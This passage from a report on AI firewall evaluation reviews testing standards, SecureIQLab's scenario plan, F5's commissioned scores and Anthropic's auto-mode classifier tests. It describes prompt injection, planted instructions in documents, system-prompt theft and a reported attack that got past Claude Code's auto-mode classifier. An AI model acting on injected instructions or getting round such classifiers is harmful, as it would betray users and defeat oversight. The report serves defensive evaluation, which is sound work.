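The certificate may also cover only part of the vendor's business, and that part might not include the team that develops the firewall, so the bank should read the scope statement before giving the certificate any weight.

### Documents closer to testing

Guidance on how to test AI systems is newer, and much of it is still in draft. NIST announced a draft guide in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and wrote that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the evaluation, and analyze and report the results. It is voluntary, and NIST took comments until 31 March. An evaluator who follows it still has to decide which benchmark suits a firewall and what score is good enough.

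A related publication, NIST AI 800-3, is about the uncertainty in benchmark scores. NIST analysed results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that a more complex statistical model often measured this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The uncertainty matters to buyers because a lead of two percentage points may be due to chance.

Evaluators will find less guidance on attacks. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document on evaluations that does not cover red teaming, the interpretation of results, or safeguard testing, which includes tests of AI firewalls.

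NIST is also preparing security control overlays for AI. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, to one kind of system. NIST plans five overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)*, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". At that time, NIST listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. The bank's chatbot would fall under the overlays for generative assistants or agents, so a vendor can't yet claim to follow a finished overlay for it.

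Europe has a finished document. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, became a European Standard in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets out 13 principles that run from design to disposal. In its drafting rules "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and the difference matters for testing:

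- Developers *shall* ensure that the systems they release have gone through testing as part of a security assessment.
- Operators, such as the bank, *shall* test the system before deployment.
- Both *should* use independent security testers with relevant skills.
- Developers *should* carry out new security tests after a major update, as if it were a new model.

A bank could therefore meet the requirements without an independent tester, and a developer could meet them without a retest after a major update. ETSI also requires systems to be able to withstand adversarial attacks, but specifies no attacks, number of attempts or success rate. It defines guardrails and recommends documenting them, but does not require a firewall.

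A separate ETSI document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess a system against the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. That same month, ETSI (2026) published a method for automated, continuous conformity assessment, arguing that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. The bank's rented model is one such system. None of these is a harmonised standard, the kind that carries legal weight under the EU's AI Act.

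ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. ISO (2025) published Part 2 in November 2025. It applies the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI systems and has testers choose their methods according to the system's risks. Part 7, on red teaming, would be more useful for a firewall. Its scope includes attack vectors and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue (ISS, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*). ISO registered the project in April 2025, and the German catalogue (DIN, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*) still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. Part 8 will cover generative systems that take and return text, such as the bank's chatbot. ISO plans to include red teaming and the interpretation of results, but this part is also unfinished, so a vendor that claims to follow either part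 is referring to a draft.

### Standards for laboratories, certifiers and auditors

Other ISO/IEC standards apply to the organisations that test and certify. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks an organisation against the relevant standard.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to have competent staff, suitable equipment, valid methods and accurate reports. Accreditation covers only the tests named in the laboratory's scope, so accreditation for testing network equipment does not cover testing AI firewalls. A laboratory can develop its own method but must show that the method suits its purpose. The standard requires impartiality but does not require the laboratory to be a separate company, so a vendor's in-house laboratory can be accredited even though the vendor has a stake in the results.

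ISO/IEC 17065, which covers bodies that certify products, processes and services, is stricter about separation. The certifier must not design, make or sell the product it certifies, and whoever decides on the certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. The certifier also needs a scheme that specifies what the product must do. If the scheme for an AI firewall required only that the product have a prompt injection filter, even an impartial certifier would have to certify a firewall whose filter worked poorly.

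ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is for bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds rules, such as what auditors must know about AI, to the general standard for auditing management systems. An auditor who follows it can establish that a vendor manages AI competently without testing the vendor's firewall against attacks.

### What "aligned with OWASP LLM01" leaves open

Suppose a vendor tells the bank that its firewall is "aligned with OWASP LLM01". The firewall presumably has some check for prompt injection. The bank would still not know:

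- **Which attacks it looks for.** LLM01 includes direct and indirect injections, and OWASP expanded the 2026 entry to cover attacks across text, images and audio, and injections that persist in an agent's memory. A filter that reads only what customers type could carry the same label as one that also scans documents and images.
- **How many attacks the vendor tried.** PromptShield, a small vendor that shares its name with the 2025 paper by Jacob and colleagues, recommends at least 25 for LLM01. A firewall that misses one attack in ten would still catch all 25 about 7% of the time (0.9^25 ≈ 0.072).
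- **At what threshold it blocks.** The vendor may have tested at a strict setting and shipped the product with a lenient one.
- **How many harmless messages it flags.** The label comes with no false positive rate.
- **Which version the vendor tested.** The detector, its rules and the model behind it may all have changed since.

The label would be equally accurate whether PromptGuard 2 had the high detection rate from Meta's own test or the much lower rate from Shire and Kim's.

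OWASP also doesn't promise that alignment stops injections. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* warned that attacks combining text with images or other media may be difficult to detect with current techniques. In another sentence from that entry, quoted in pidsec's *OWASP LLM01:2025*, OWASP doubts whether any foolproof prevention exists. In the 2026 edition, OWASP advises developers to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens.

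A useful claim would give more detail, as in this invented example: "Version 4.2, at the default threshold, caught 1,720 of 2,000 indirect injections in text and flagged 12 of 10,000 harmless banking messages in September 2026." The detection rate is 86% and the false positive rate is 0.12%. If one message in a thousand were such an attack, about 42% of alerts would be real. A bank would still need to know who ran the test and where the attacks came from, but it could compare this result with a test on its own traffic.

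### A minimum detection rate

The OWASP list, MITRE ATLAS, NIST's framework and profile, ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI EN 304 223 set no minimum detection rate for an AI firewall. The accreditation standards apply to the tester or certifier, and the testing protocol from AMTSO, a security-industry body, covers how testers conduct and disclose a test. F5's *Setting the standard* (2026) goes further, claiming that "broadly accepted, rigorous standards" for judging whether AI security controls work do not yet exist. F5 sells such controls and was promoting the NSS Labs papers it had helped to develop, so it had a reason to emphasise the gap. The documents described here are consistent with its claim, though a private certification scheme or a buyer's contract could still set a minimum rate.

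The case for a minimum requirement is that buyers have little other evidence for judging products. A vendor could sell a keyword filter like Shire and Kim's baseline, which missed nearly every attack, as "aligned with LLM01". A minimum requirement with a common test would keep such products off a bank's shortlist and spare smaller buyers an evaluation they can't afford.

ETSI similarly wrote a baseline standard for internet-connected household devices and then a separate test specification. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* quotes Germany's federal cybersecurity office as saying that the specification makes results comparable. Some of the faults that baseline covers are easy to define, such as an easily guessable password, which a tester can check for. But a firewall's detection rate depends on which attacks the tester picks from an unlimited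 supply, and the results for PromptGuard 2 show how much that choice can change the rate.

A minimum detection rate would also need a limit on false positives. In Sendín's comparison, Google's firewall would have met a minimum of 80% and Amazon's would have failed, although Google's flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts. Amazon might then pass by lowering its threshold and blocking more harmless prompts. The right limits depend on the application. A chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours can tolerate more missed injections than one that sends email. NIST says requirements vary too much between uses of AI, so its TEVV-Athlon draft describes a four-stage method for building customised assessments.

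A tester needs about 300 randomly sampled attacks, with none missed, to show with 95% confidence that a firewall catches at least 99% of attacks. Showing a false positive rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 randomly sampled harmless messages, with none flagged. The catch rate applies only to attacks like those in the sample.

Standards bodies are also slow compared with attackers. ISO's red-teaming document was still in preparation sixteen months after registration, whereas Cisco says it added a newly published attack to its products in three days. If a standard included a fixed set of attacks, vendors could train on it, and test results would soon measure how well they had done so. Keeping the test data secret and replacing it regularly would help. NIST has announced a programme that tests AI models on data their developers have not seen, although its first three tasks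 are in image analysis.

The objections make a single minimum performance level for every AI firewall a bad idea at present. They are much weaker against a standard that specified how to measure and report performance, including the attack types, sample sizes, threshold, false positive rate and version, but let the buyer or a sector's regulator set the required level. A fixed minimum could work sooner for narrow functions such as detecting payment card numbers, because a tester can generate as many new examples as needed and know the right answer for each. The standard would still have to define which formats count.

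## SecureIQLab's 2026 test plan for AI firewalls

In March 2026, SecureIQLab, a commercial testing laboratory in Austin, Texas, published a plan to run the same attacks against several AI firewalls. A bank that wants measurements of these products needs such a comparison. SecureIQLab registered the plan with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit association of security vendors and testers. In its announcement, SecureIQLab (2026) called this the first independent method for measuring whether AI firewalls stop attacks "or merely claim to".

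SecureIQLab named 18 products it was considering, each from a different vendor. Some are specialist products, such as Lasso for Application and Check Point's Lakera. Others come from companies that already carry or filter their customers' web traffic, including Akamai, Cloudflare and F5. The list includes Google's Model Armor, which Sendín also tested, but not Cisco AI Defense or the filters from Amazon and Microsoft. A bank therefore could not use even a full set of results to compare Cisco with its rivals.

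SecureIQLab planned to publish the results on 20 July 2026, but as of October it does not appear to have done so. The plan describes the laboratory's method but gives no evidence of how well any of the 18 products work.

### The 32 scenarios

| Part | Scenarios | What the laboratory tries |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | Direct, indirect and disguised injections; toxic content in the document index; personal and payment card data typed by users; oversized prompts; floods of requests |
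| Output | 13 | Leaks of confidential data, including from one user's session to another's; dangerous code, database queries and emails; toxic content; unsafe use of plugins; theft of the system prompt; invented citations |
| Retrieval | 3 | Weaknesses in the document index; documents with hidden instructions; documents with planted misinformation |
| False positives | 8 | Harmless messages that resemble attacks |

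Each scenario is a type of input, not a single prompt. SecureIQLab states the objective of each in a sentence or two and asks readers to contact it for the details. It does not publish the number of attacks per scenario, so outsiders can't work out how large a difference between two products' results must be to be statistically significant.

The false positive scenarios are the best part of the design, because each is a harmless counterpart to an attack elsewhere in the plan. One attack scenario submits payment card numbers, and its counterpart submits 16-digit numbers unrelated to payments. Another attack sends huge prompts to exhaust computing resources, and its counterpart asks for a summary of a long contract or manual. A firewall with a crude rule, such as blocking every 16-digit number, would pass the attack test but fail the harmless one.

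However, all eight scenarios consist of difficult cases. The laboratory lists no scenario with ordinary messages, such as questions about a bank fee, which make up most of a chatbot's traffic. The bank therefore couldn't use the result to estimate how many of its own alerts would be real.

Some of the attack scenarios partly measure the safety of the application itself. In one, SecureIQLab checks whether database queries written by the model are "safely parameterized", meaning that the application keeps data separate from commands before running a query. In another, it checks whether the application properly encodes web code written by the model. Both are normally the application developer's job, and in this test SecureIQLab sets up the application. If it sets up a safe one, every firewall will appear to pass these scenarios.

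The model behind the test applications creates a similar difficulty, because a well-trained model may refuse an attack that the firewall let through. SecureIQLab does not name the model. Meta dealt with this problem in its AgentDojo comparison by first measuring how many attacks succeeded with no defence. SecureIQLab's steps do not include an unprotected run.

### Running the test

SecureIQLab plans to connect the test applications to login, logging and monitoring systems, as a large company would, and to give each vendor's product a separate environment. The applications hold public and internal documents and made-up personal data. SecureIQLab also plants marker values, known as canaries, in the data so that it can recognise a leak when a canary appears in a reply. Canaries do not help identify toxic content or misinformation, and SecureIQLab does not explain how it judges those.

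SecureIQLab tests each product with its vendor's recommended default settings. It turns on all generally available protections relevant to the test, adds no custom rules, and promises to disclose any exceptions. This is sensible because many customers never change the defaults, and it stops a vendor's engineers from tuning the product for the test. But some vendors choose stricter default thresholds than others. Finding out which product has the better detector would require comparing detection rates at the same false positive rate, which the plan does not include.

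After a basic check that each product works, SecureIQLab attacks it with automated scripts and human testers. In some attacks, the attacker extracts information gradually over several messages. The laboratory repeats each test case because both the model and the firewall can respond differently to the same input, but it doesn't say how many times, only that there will be "multiple iterations". If an attack succeeds in one run out of ten on average, the chance that it fails in every run, and so goes undetected, is 73% with three runs (0.9³ ≈ 0.73) and about 4% with 30. The laboratory also gives no rule for scoring an attack that the firewall blocks in only some runs.

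It is also unclear how much the attacks will differ between products. The plan refers to predefined test cases, but when SecureIQLab (2026) announced that its testing platform, SOCx, would cover AI firewalls, it said that SOCx uses AI agents that generate and adapt scenarios in real time and learn from each engagement. Adaptive attacks are more realistic, since real attackers also adapt. But they make results harder to compare, because two products may face different attacks, and the product tested last may face better ones. SecureIQLab could avoid this problem by comparing products on a fixed set of attacks, running a separate adaptive test, and reporting the two results separately.

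### Scoring

SecureIQLab gives separate scores for security and for "operational efficiency", which covers matters such as deployment, administration and links to a company's other security systems. The security score depends on whether the firewall blocks an attack and whether it logs it:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocked and logged | 100% |
| Blocked, not logged | 75% |
| Logged, not blocked | 25% |
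| Neither | 0% |

The laboratory penalises silent blocking because security staff cannot investigate an attack they don't know about, connect it with other activity or prove to an auditor that the firewall stopped it. At the bank, a log might show that one customer account had sent 40 slightly different injections in an evening, and staff could then suspend the account before one got through.

The trouble is that a single number cannot show which of the two functions failed. Suppose that SecureIQLab sends 100 equally weighted attacks to each of three invented products:

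| Product | Blocked and logged | Blocked only | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| B | 75 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75 |

For a chatbot that can send email, Product A is clearly the better choice. It stops every attack but doesn't report any of them. Product B lets 25 attacks through without recording them, though it keeps perfect records of those it stops. The bank could make up for A's fault by logging the chatbot's traffic itself, although it would still have to find the attacks in that log. It has no similar remedy for B, and an attacker who found one of the 25 could use it repeatedly.

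Publishing the number of attacks in each of the four outcomes would solve this. SecureIQLab promises to document which tests each product passed, partly passed and failed. But if "partly passed" includes both silent blocking and logging without blocking, readers still won't know which of those attacks succeeded.

Default settings can also greatly affect this score. If a vendor recommended that customers start in a mode that only records attacks, and the laboratory followed that advice, the product could score at most 25% on any attack, however good its detector.

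The scale does not fit the false positive scenarios, because it gives full marks for blocking and logging a message, which is a mistake when the message is harmless. SecureIQLab must intend to score these scenarios differently, but the plan contains no rule for doing so. Suppose all 32 scenarios counted equally and a blocked harmless message scored zero. A firewall that blocked and logged every message would then get full marks in the 24 attack scenarios and zero in the other eight, for a total of 75%. It would tie with products A, B and C even though it made the chatbot unusable.

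SecureIQLab says it weights the scenarios by risk and by relevance to companies, but it has not published the weights. Five of the 24 attack scenarios have prompt injection in their names, so a good injection detector might have a large influence on the total score even before weighting.

The operational score has six categories, each marked on its own four-step scale. SecureIQLab also plans to measure how much each firewall slows down requests, but none of the six scales includes speed. A bank would have to look for the delay separately in the report, and it could matter a great deal if the firewall uses a language model as a judge.

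### Disputes, withdrawals and money

Vendors see their preliminary results before publication and have two weeks to dispute them with evidence. If a vendor shows that SecureIQLab configured its product wrongly, the laboratory can repeat the affected tests. It applies any change in scoring to all vendors and makes the final decision on disputes. SecureIQLab gives vendors time to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities before making them public.

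A vendor can ask to withdraw on three grounds: its product is outside the scope, it is not yet generally available, or publication would not serve the public interest. If the vendor withdraws before the laboratory has finished configuring the products, the report will list it as "Participant, not tested". If it withdraws after testing, the label will be "Tested, not published".

Vendors may make this request until the end of the dispute period, by which time they know their scores. The first two grounds should be obvious before testing starts, so a vendor wanting to hide a bad result would have to cite the public interest, which SecureIQLab does not define. The labels are a useful safeguard because they at least show readers that a result exists. If several products carried the second label, a buyer should assume that the published average was too favorable.

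SecureIQLab says that it funded the test itself and that no vendor commissioned it. It can still earn money from the results, because vendors can buy the right to use them in marketing. SecureIQLab (2026) also described an earlier test of cloud firewalls as self-funded, and invited vendors to ask about reprints and badge licences. Two weeks after the full results of that test came out, Palo Alto Networks (2026) promoted them, saying in the headline that they validated its "Cloud Leadership". A vendor might want the rights for this kind of promotion, though the promotion does not establish that Palo Alto Networks paid for them.

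SecureIQLab can expect more income from a test in which many products do well, because a vendor with a bad score has no use for a badge. But a laboratory known for generous marks would soon struggle to sell its badges, and SecureIQLab has published bad results. Security scores in its cloud firewall test ranged from 36.3% to 98.5% (SecureIQLab, 2026). It has also done a paid test for F5, one of the 18 vendors. The plan's conflict-of-interest statement covers only the selection of vendors, where SecureIQLab says it has no known conflicts. The laboratory is more independent than a vendor testing its own product, or than ML6 testing its partner's, but it still has some stake in the results.

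### What the AMTSO standard checks

AMTSO's members wrote their standard for tests of antivirus software. AMTSO (2018) announced its adoption in May of that year, after twenty vendors and testers had drafted it. SecureIQLab's plan follows version 1.3. The previous version, AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), has these main requirements:

- **Notice.** The tester must send or publish its plan at least five business days before the test starts.
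- **Disclosure.** The plan must explain the purpose, method, product settings and scoring, and give reasonable information about where the samples come from. The tester also has to disclose conflicts of interest.
- **Equal treatment.** The tester must treat all products alike, whoever commissioned the test. Showing the samples to some vendors in advance would be unfair.
- **Vendors' rights and duties.** Any vendor in the test can become a "participant" at no extra charge, which lets it check how the tester configured its product and comment on the results. In return, it must disclose any important difference between the product in the test and the one that customers get.

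SecureIQLab appears to have met the notice requirement. According to AMTSO's register entry, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the laboratory gave notice on 23 March for a test starting on 4 April.

Vendors may not change a product during a test to influence the result, but they may make general improvements. This distinction is hard to enforce for AI firewalls that run as cloud services. SecureIQLab planned about five weeks of testing, and Cisco responded to a newly published attack in three days, so a vendor could legitimately change a lot during the test.

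AMTSO states that the standard does not assure the accuracy of test results, and that its confirmation of a test is not an endorsement. Testers must explain why their samples are relevant, but AMTSO does not promise to check that the samples are the right ones. A laboratory could send every product the same few outdated injections, describe them openly and probably still satisfy the rules on notice, disclosure and equal treatment. When SecureIQLab published the cloud firewall results, John Hawes, AMTSO's chief operating officer, similarly said the standard is meant to show whether the tester applied its method "equally to every product".

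Two mistakes in SecureIQLab's plan, which AMTSO hosts on its website, show the limits of registration. The first is in a table that links the scenarios to OWASP's list of risks. SecureIQLab says it uses the 2025 edition, but two of the first eight scenarios have numbers and names from the 2023 edition. The table therefore puts oversized prompts under "LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption" and floods of requests under "LLM04: Model Denial of Service", although the 2025 edition covers both under LLM10 and uses LLM04 for data and model poisoning. A bank that used the table to check its coverage of the 2025 risks would get a wrong answer.

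The second mistake is in the signed attestation at the end, which gives the test's AMTSO number as TP158, the number of the cloud firewall test. AMTSO lists the AI firewall test as TP193. SecureIQLab presumably reused an older document. Neither mistake would make the test unfair to any vendor or change a score. But if a wrong number on the attestation can get through registration, buyers should not assume that anyone at AMTSO has examined the choice of attacks.

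AMTSO advises testers to choose samples that they can give to vendors for checking, or to provide enough evidence for vendors to fix the fault. In antivirus testing, both sides can examine a file and establish whether it is harmful. Disputes over injections are harder to settle, because whether a sentence is an attack depends on its context. If SecureIQLab gave vendors its attacks, it would also need new ones for its next comparison.

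SecureIQLab's announcement called the method "AMTSO-compliant" before testing had begun. This could only mean that the laboratory intended to follow the standard, because AMTSO decides whether to confirm a test and does not guarantee that it will. In June 2026, AMTSO's register showed no compliance status for the AI firewall test. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), the register's entry for another laboratory's finished test, lists two vendors that became participants, six that did not, two comment periods, and the status "Confirmed Compliant" with a link to a report.

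SecureIQLab had allowed for delays in case vendors were unavailable or needed time to fix vulnerabilities, so the missing results do not show that anything went wrong. Until the results are published, a vendor's advertised participation in the test gives buyers no information about how well its product performs.

### Agents and other exclusions

SecureIQLab leaves the following outside its comparison:

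- products that assess how a company has set up its AI systems or data, but do not intervene while those systems run
- cloud access and browser isolation products with no in-line controls for language models
- systems for training, fine-tuning and managing models
- general API gateways and web application firewalls with no functions specific to language models
- standalone firewalls for agents and for their MCP connections to tools

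Most of these exclusions are reasonable because the products do a different job, but excluding agent and MCP firewalls leaves a much larger gap. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes one such product, which SecureIQLab would not test. It checks MCP servers, plugins and "skills" for malicious instructions, excessive permissions and supply-chain risks.

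The exclusion also affects vendors that are on the list. Check Point sells a network firewall that detects MCP traffic and controls which tools an agent may use. The company says its researchers found security weaknesses in 40% of 10,000 MCP servers, but it has a commercial interest in that finding. SecureIQLab may mention such controls as background, but they cannot change a product's score. Two firewalls could therefore get the same score even if only one inspects the traffic between an agent and its tools.

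In one of the 32 scenarios, which concerns tools, SecureIQLab tries to manipulate the model's output so that a plugin does something unsafe, and checks whether the firewall prevents it. At the bank, for example, an injection could make the chatbot email a statement to a stranger. The scenario does not appear to cover a tool that is itself malicious, such as Cisco's example of an email tool that secretly copies messages to an outsider. The plan also has no scenario for a tool that changes after the bank has approved it, instructions passed from one agent to another, or a series of actions that are each permitted but cause harm together.

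SecureIQLab could argue that agent firewalls need their own test and that mixing them with chatbot filters would make the comparison less fair, which is a good reason to leave them out of a first version. Because they are left out, a high score should matter little to a bank that plans to let an agent move money or edit customer records. The plan also leaves out validation engines because it covers only products that act while an AI system is in use, so the results would not resolve Mehta's question about how accurate Cisco's engine is.

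### The August test of web application firewalls

In August 2026 SecureIQLab published results that include prompt injection, but from a different test and for a different class of product. The test covered 12 cloud services that protect websites and APIs, the current form of the web application firewall. SecureIQLab registered the test with AMTSO as TP169 and described it as self-funded.

The products' scores for defence against prompt injection ranged from 35% to 100%, and nine of the 12 scored 100%. The products averaged 99.4% for handling unsafe model output. SecureIQLab concluded that the gap in AI defences was narrower than it appeared from the range of scores and was specific to certain techniques.

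The nine perfect scores are surprising. None of the four AI firewalls in Sendín's comparison caught more than 85% of attacks, and it would be odd if most web application firewalls were better at this than specialised products. The two tests used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but it seems most likely that SecureIQLab's injections were easy to catch. There may also have been few of them. SecureIQLab sent each product 1,608 attacks of all kinds, but its summary does not give the number of injections, and a product that misses some attacks can still catch every one in a small set. The test identifies the three products that did worse, but it can't help a buyer choose among the other nine.

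The laboratory measured false alarms mainly on ordinary web traffic. Four products flagged none of the 1,452 harmless web requests, and the worst flagged 275, or 18.9%. Only 35 other harmless cases involved language models. Even if those 35 were a random sample, a product that passed them all could have a false positive rate as high as about 8% on such messages, at 95% confidence. A bank would need many more cases before it let the product block customers.

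The products' tools for helping staff manage AI security also scored anywhere from zero to 100%. According to SecureIQLab, these scores varied widely even among products that blocked AI attacks almost perfectly, which supports its decision to look at more than blocking in the AI firewall plan.

SecureIQLab places each product in one of four tiers, the highest being "Leader", based on its overall security and operational scores. It left the language model results out of those scores, so a product that scored 35% on prompt injection could still be a Leader. A bank choosing a firewall for its chatbot should check the separate injection score before the tier.

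## F5's commissioned test and the NSS Labs method

F5, one of the 18 vendors on SecureIQLab's list, already advertises a SecureIQLab score for its AI firewall, AI Guardrails. The score comes from a separate test that F5 commissioned. F5 (2026) announced in March that the product had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attack inputs (98.36%) across ten categories.

The announcement gave scores for five of the categories, all better than the overall result. F5's lowest published score, for unsafe outputs, appears only on the company's separate results page.

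| Category | Blocked | Let through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | 99.72% | 3 |
| Harmful content and bias | 99.67% | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 99.33% | 7 |
| Sensitive data leakage | 99.01% | 10 |
| Excessive agency | 98.68% | 13 |
| Unsafe outputs | 95.7% | 43 |
| All ten categories | 98.36% | 16 |

Neither page gives scores for the other four categories. If all ten categories were the same size, those four would average about 97.9%, so at least one of them would also be below the overall score. The injection score probably covers only direct injections, since F5 describes inputs that the firewall stopped before they reached the model. A bank worried about instructions planted in a supplier's file would need a separate score for that kind of attack.

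These pages also omit the product's version, its threshold and any custom rules, so a bank can't tell whether it would get the tested configuration by default. They give no false positive rate for AI Guardrails. All 19,679 inputs were attacks, so a product that blocked every message would have scored 100%, and a bank can't work out from the score how many alerts would be real attacks. F5 offers the full report to anyone who fills in a form, and a bank should check it for the missing details before relying on the score.

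F5 announced a second SecureIQLab test at the same time, in which AI Guardrails worked alongside F5's web application firewall. SecureIQLab sent about 2,000 harmful and harmless inputs, from roughly 40 test cases, with ordinary company traffic in the background. The web firewall alone stopped 19% of the attacks on the language model, and adding AI Guardrails raised this to 97%. This baseline is useful because it shows how much AI Guardrails added, but F5 gives no such baseline for the 98.36% figure.

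However, the two products together stopped only 95% of prompt injections in the second test, compared with 99.33% in the first, so the share that got through was about seven times as large. The second set of attacks may have been harder, or it may have been very small. F5 does not give the number of injections, and if there were only 20, a single miss would account for the whole 5%. F5 reports "93.4% false positive avoidance", but this figure is for the web firewall, and presumably means that it flagged 6.6% of harmless requests.

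### Sampling error and repeated attempts

If the 19,679 inputs are independent, chance should have little effect on the score. The standard error would be √(0.9836 × 0.0164 / 19,679), or about 0.09 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.2 points.

Attack inputs are rarely independent, though. A laboratory can turn one attack into dozens by rewording, translating or encoding it, and a firewall that recognises one variant will probably recognise many of the others. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

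*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *m* is the number of variants of each attack, and ρ measures how closely the variants pass or fail together, from 0 (independently) to 1 (always together).

F5 does not say how many distinct attacks the 19,679 inputs came from. The second test had about 50 inputs per test case. At the same ratio, the first test would have had about 390 distinct cases, and the margin would be about 0.9 points if ρ were 0.5 and 1.3 points if ρ were 1. Even with the wider margin, the result supports the claim that AI Guardrails stopped nearly everything SecureIQLab sent, but it would not justify preferring the product to a rival that scored 97.5% in a similar test.

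The margin also does not account for attacks the laboratory left out. If SecureIQLab missed a whole technique, testing another million inputs of the same kinds would not reveal the omission.

A small miss rate can still be a problem when an attacker keeps trying. If each try has the same independent chance *q* of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. The table applies this formula to F5's figures.

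| Result used | Chance per try | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, first test | 0.67% | about 103 | about 446 |
| All categories, first test | 1.64% | about 42 | about 181 |
| Unsafe outputs, first test | 4.3% | about 16 | about 68 |
| Prompt injection, second test | 5% | about 14 | about 58 |

Independence is a convenient assumption here too, because a firewall may give the same verdict whenever it sees the same text. If it does, resending a blocked message would never work, but an attacker who found any of the 323 inputs that got through could reuse it until somebody fixed the fault. The figure of 42 tries applies to an attacker who picks at random from inputs like SecureIQLab's. An adaptive attacker should need fewer, and neither the margin of error nor the table accounts for this.

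The bank can limit the number of tries by suspending an account after, for example, five blocked messages. An attacker with the overall 1.64% chance per try would then have about an 8% chance of success in five tries. Suspending accounts would do little against instructions planted in documents, because the customer whose question brings up the document is usually not the attacker.

### Anthropic's test of auto mode

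In a test that Anthropic commissioned, no attack on Claude Code succeeded. Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve many of its actions. In auto mode, a classifier instead reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Other detectors scan what the tools return for planted instructions. Auto mode is therefore a kind of AI firewall that the model's developer has built into the product.

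According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the same browser connection for both products.

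| Agent and models | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | No additional safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |

The true rate could still be above zero even though no runs succeeded. As with Cisco's 208 clean tests, the upper limit on the true rate after *n* independent runs with no successes is roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or about 0.4% for 720 runs.

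But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack, so they show only whether the agent's answer varies. The share of new scenarios in which an attacker would succeed at least once in ten runs must be estimated from a sample of 72, which gives a limit of about 4%. This limit applies only to scenarios like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test does not show how well the newer models would resist attacks designed for them.

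The test is also weak evidence that auto mode itself works. The average success rate of 0.09% across three models, with 720 runs each, equals about two successes in 2,160 runs, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Anthropic itself says the results are best read as a measurement of the underlying model. The test gives much better evidence about OpenAI's safeguard, Auto-review, because it cut successful attacks from 137 to 42 out of 720. Anthropic adds that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the current figure may differ.

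Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its results, an outside researcher reported that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode had succeeded in three or four of five runs. Both results can be correct, because the limits calculated from zero successes apply only to the kinds of attack in the sample, and an attacker can use another kind. Five runs are few, but enough to show that this attack's success rate was well above 0.4%. If the rate were 0.4%, the chance of three or more successes in five independent runs would be less than one in a million.

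Anthropic also published a more direct test of the classifier. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic examples of attacks the classifier had missed, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Holding back some of the attacks makes this retest more convincing than Cisco's, which appears to have repeated the original 208 tests. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's faults.

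Anthropic also compared auto mode with the human approval it replaces. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89% of the same ones. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands can still do better than tired people approving requests.

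Anthropic's account, like F5's, gives no false positive rate. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The 10% would also include any sessions in which only harmless actions were blocked.

### What a commission changes

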